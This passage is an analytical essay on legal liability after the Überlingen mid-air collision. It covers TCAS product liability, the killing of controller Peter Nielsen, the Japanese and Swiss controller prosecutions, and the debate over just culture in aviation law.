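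This result is compatible with the BFU's finding that neither TCAS unit malfunctioned, because product liability also covers a device that works as designed if its design or instructions are defective. Engineers had known of the reversal flaw since 2000, so it was hard to present as an unknowable risk. The claim about the instructions looks weaker, because the manufacturer's guide gave the advisory priority over the current clearance, though it also called TCAS a "backup".

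### The killing of Peter Nielsen

Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect, lost his wife and both his children aboard the Tupolev and held Nielsen personally responsible. On 24 February 2004 he went to Nielsen's home in Kloten, near Zurich, and stabbed him to death. Nielsen's wife and three children were there. Police arrested Kaloyev soon afterwards.

In October 2005 a Zurich court convicted Kaloyev of intentional killing and sentenced him to eight years. A higher Zurich court later reduced the sentence because the first court had not given enough weight to his mental state. In August 2007 the Federal Supreme Court overturned a decision to release him early, but he was free by November, after about three and a half years in custody.

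Nielsen had told investigators that he worked under stressful conditions that night. His death ended the case against him, so no court decided whether his late order to the Tupolev was a crime. The Japanese trials provide the closest rulings on a similar question.

### The Japanese controllers

Tokyo police referred the trainee controller, his supervisor and the captain of the 747 to prosecutors in May 2003. In March 2004 the prosecutors indicted only the two controllers, for professional negligence. Their lawyer argued that the pilots were responsible.

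The Tokyo District Court acquitted both the trainee and the supervisor in March 2006. It held that the trainee could not have foreseen the accident and that his mixing up the flight numbers had not caused it. The presiding judge, Hisaharu Yasui, also thought it inappropriate to prosecute individual controllers or pilots in such a case. In April 2008 the Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittals and sentenced the trainee to 12 months in prison and the supervisor to 18, both suspended for three years. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions on 26 October 2010.

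The central difficulty was that the 747's captain had received a "climb" advisory and kept descending. The defence could say that his decision, and not the controller's slip, had brought the aircraft together. The Supreme Court's majority rejected this in three steps:

- The order was dangerous in itself, because it sent the 747 down when TCAS was likely to send the DC-10 down from almost the same height.
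- The captain's decision did not break the chain of causation. He had already begun to descend, the rules did not say which command had priority, and the controller's order had strongly influenced him. His conduct was therefore not abnormal.
- The controllers could foresee the danger, since they knew that aircraft converging so closely would probably receive advisories.

Justice Ryuko Sakurai dissented. She did not accept that the mistaken order was the legal cause of the injuries, or that the controllers could have foreseen how the two crews and their TCAS units would respond. Her objection has some force, because a controller in Tokyo could not see which aircraft TCAS was directing to climb and which to descend. The majority's argument is stronger on the captain's behaviour. Controllers rely every day on crews obeying them, so it would be strange to call that obedience unforeseeable.

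In 2006, the year of the acquittals, the Japanese government also agreed to pay Japan Airlines and an insurer 82.4 million yen in compensation.

### Swiss controllers after Überlingen

Swiss prosecutors have since charged controllers over incidents in which nobody was hurt. The offence is negligent disruption of public transport, under Article 237 of the criminal code. It requires negligence that causes a concrete danger to somebody's life or health. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. Three cases reached the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht).

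| Incident | Lower courts | Federal Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2011: nearly simultaneous take-off clearances on crossing runways at Zurich | Acquitted, then convicted on appeal in 2018 | Conviction overturned, October 2019 |
| 22 August 2012: airliner taking off at Zurich towards a light aircraft's approach path | Convicted in 2019, then acquitted on appeal in 2021 | Acquittal upheld, June 2022 |
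| 12 April 2013: Ryanair jet climbs towards a TAP Air Portugal jet | Convicted in 2018 | Conviction upheld, June 2019 |

The 2013 case matters most here because TCAS was part of the defence. A Ryanair crew asked to climb without giving their call sign. The controller assumed the request came from another Ryanair flight and cleared that flight to climb. The first crew thought the clearance was for them and read it back with their own call sign, but the controller did not react. Their Boeing came within 0.8 nautical miles and 650 feet of another jet, when the minimum separation was 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Both crews followed the TCAS commands to avoid each other.

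The defence argued that the warning systems had kept the risk under control. The judges answered that such systems exist to warn of dangers, and that TCAS's commands to both crews to manoeuvre indicated that a collision was close, according to Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2019 8* (2019), an extract from the Federal Criminal Court's judgment. The court thus treated the advisories as evidence against the controller. He received a suspended fine of 60 daily units of 300 francs. According to 1815.ch's *Abstände zwischen Flugzeugen nicht eingehalten*, it was the first conviction of a controller that the Federal Supreme Court had confirmed.

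In *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), the law firm VISCHER criticised the decision. It objected that the controller is only one link in a safety chain deliberately built with several levels, and that criminal law should not punish slight negligence when another level has corrected the mistake. It also reported that prosecutors had punished the Ryanair pilot for the same offence because the pilot had climbed on a clearance meant for someone else.

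In the 2012 case the aircraft came much closer, to about 265 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically, yet the controller was acquitted. Bundesgericht's *6B_427/2021* (2022) explains why. He had told the light aircraft to turn one second before the alarm sounded in the tower, and then ordered a tighter turn. The airliner's TCAS issued only a traffic advisory. The judges accepted that he had raised the level of danger in the abstract, but found no serious likelihood of injury in what actually happened. (Skyguide's statement on the earlier acquittal, Skyguide's account of the 2021 ruling, stressed that he had not been negligent. The Federal Supreme Court decided the case on the lack of concrete danger.)

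The lower courts in the take-off case disagreed about how much a controller can be expected to manage. Bärtschi (2019), in *Neues aus Literatur und Judikatur*, quotes the first court's view that the controller could not fully control his working environment. The appeal court called the conditions very demanding but thought a comparable controller could have coped. In *6B_332/2019* (Bundesgericht, 2019), the Federal Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

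Mueller (2020), in *Just Culture im Strafrecht*, compares this result with the Ryanair case and concludes that the courts are struggling, since similar lapses of attention led to one conviction and one acquittal. The test of concrete danger partly explains the difference, but it gives controllers little guidance, because whether a lapse is criminal depends on how the aircraft move afterwards, which a controller cannot know in advance. A collection of Swiss aviation rulings compiled by FFAC (2025), which runs a legal platform on aviation, lists no criminal judgment against a controller after 2022.

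### Just culture

Critics of such prosecutions usually appeal to just culture, the principle that people should be able to report honest mistakes without punishment, while gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. In a 1997 passage reprinted in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Sveits* (2019), the psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

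EU Regulation 376/2014 made the principle law. It requires aviation staff to report certain occurrences and forbids employers from penalising them on the basis of their reports, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. States must also not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements that they learn of only through such a report. But this duty is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still act where that law requires it.

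Supporters of just culture make two main arguments. The first is that people report less when they fear prosecution. Switzerland's civil aviation office (BAZL) argues in *Safety* that weak protection leads to too few reports with too little detail. This is plausible, particularly for near-misses that nobody else noticed, but the office gives no measurement there. A useful test would compare the number and detail of Swiss controllers' reports before and after the June 2019 conviction, using pilots' reports from the same period as a check.

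The second argument is that courts look for a guilty person and miss the systemic causes. The Bülach trial is a partial counterexample, because the court convicted managers for a staffing practice that the BFU had also named as a systemic cause. But the court did not examine the head of the company, and it could not deal with unclear international rules or a flaw in the TCAS software.

One argument against immunity concerns the victims. Vladimir Savchuk, a relative of victims of the collision, welcomed the Bülach verdict because he wanted to warn others more than to see people punished. Immunity could also remove managers' legal reason to fix arrangements they know are dangerous. In the Japanese case, Justice Koji Miyakawa wrote a separate opinion supporting the conviction. The defence had argued that sparing controllers from punishment would make accident investigations more effective, but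 he doubted that the public would accept this.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The case for protection is strongest for a controller who reports a harmless slip, because without the report there may be nothing to learn from, and weakest for managers who have tolerated a known risk for years. A law could protect the controller and still allow the managers to be prosecuted, which is roughly what the European regulation does.

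What happens to statements made to safety investigators is harder to settle. VISCHER warned that people who speak openly to investigators may incriminate themselves. According to FFAC's collection, the Swiss federal courts limited this risk in 2020 and 2021 by ruling that a criminal court may use such statements only with the speaker's consent. But Switzerland has since removed the investigators' duty to tell witnesses that they may remain silent. The official explanation, reported in FFAC's *Gesetzesaenderungen 2024 betr. Revision VSZV* (2025), was that a right to silence contradicts just culture. Yet a duty to speak itself contradicts just culture unless speakers are protected. FFAC also doubts that an ordinance is enough to enforce such a duty.

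The Swiss civil aviation office itself rarely imposes fines. Marc Keusch of the office reported that at most 5% of its proceedings ended in one. There were 24 fines in 2021, mostly for private and other general aviation pilots, and no controller was fined that year in connection with the European regulation. In *JC aus Sicht Regulator*, Keusch (2022) still wanted national law to complete what the regulation had begun.

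A revision of the Aviation Act is meant to do this. The government's draft, in BAZL's *Änderung des Luftfahrtgesetzes* (2024), includes a section on just culture. Bluewin's *Airports and airlines should be able to use facial recognition* reports that the same revision would have the federal Attorney General conduct criminal investigations of aviation accidents and serious incidents. The revision would therefore protect people who report and concentrate prosecutions in one office. The National Council, the lower house, passed it by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026, according to AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026). The Swiss Parliament's *Luftfahrtgesetz. Änderung* (2025) shows that the upper house's committee had finished its work by 19 August.

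### Does the priority of the advisory shift liability?

The Swiss judgment on the Ryanair case suggests that a controller's liability does not end when TCAS issues an advisory, even though pilots must then obey TCAS over the controller. A controller who negligently brings two aircraft together has created the danger before TCAS responds to it, and he stays liable for that even if the crews obey the advisory and nobody is hurt.

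A controller's liability afterwards is less certain. ICAO's procedures relieve him of responsibility for separation during the manoeuvre, but the Swiss judges did not have to apply this rule, because both crews complied and the charge concerned the controller's earlier mistake. A controller who knowingly contradicted a reported advisory would be in a much worse position than Nielsen, who had not heard of any advisory.

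The legal position of pilots has changed more. Japan's Supreme Court excused the 747's captain partly because there was no rule on which command to follow. ICAO has had such a rule since November 2003, so a captain who made the same choice today could not use that excuse. A controller on trial could argue that disobeying an advisory is now abnormal and breaks the chain of causation. Prosecutors could answer with EUROCONTROL's radar data, which show that crews still fail to follow advisories often enough for a controller to expect it. They could also repeat the court's point that a controller's order influences the pilot who hears it.

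An airline's liability depends largely on its manuals and training. Bashkirian Airlines had no clear international procedure to follow, but an airline that gave its pilots the contradictory passages of the Tupolev manual today would be departing from one. In that case, the crew's fault could be hard to separate from the airline's, because a pilot who had never practised refusing a controller's instruction might reasonably blame the training.

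Giving TCAS priority over controllers weakens the manufacturers' defence that it only assists a pilot who makes the final decision, because the rules oblige the pilot to follow an advisory within seconds, with no time to check it. An autopilot that flies the advisory would weaken that defence further. The Spanish courts held the manufacturers liable for a collision in which one crew had disobeyed TCAS, but they have not had to decide a case in which both crews obeyed an advisory that turned out to be wrong.
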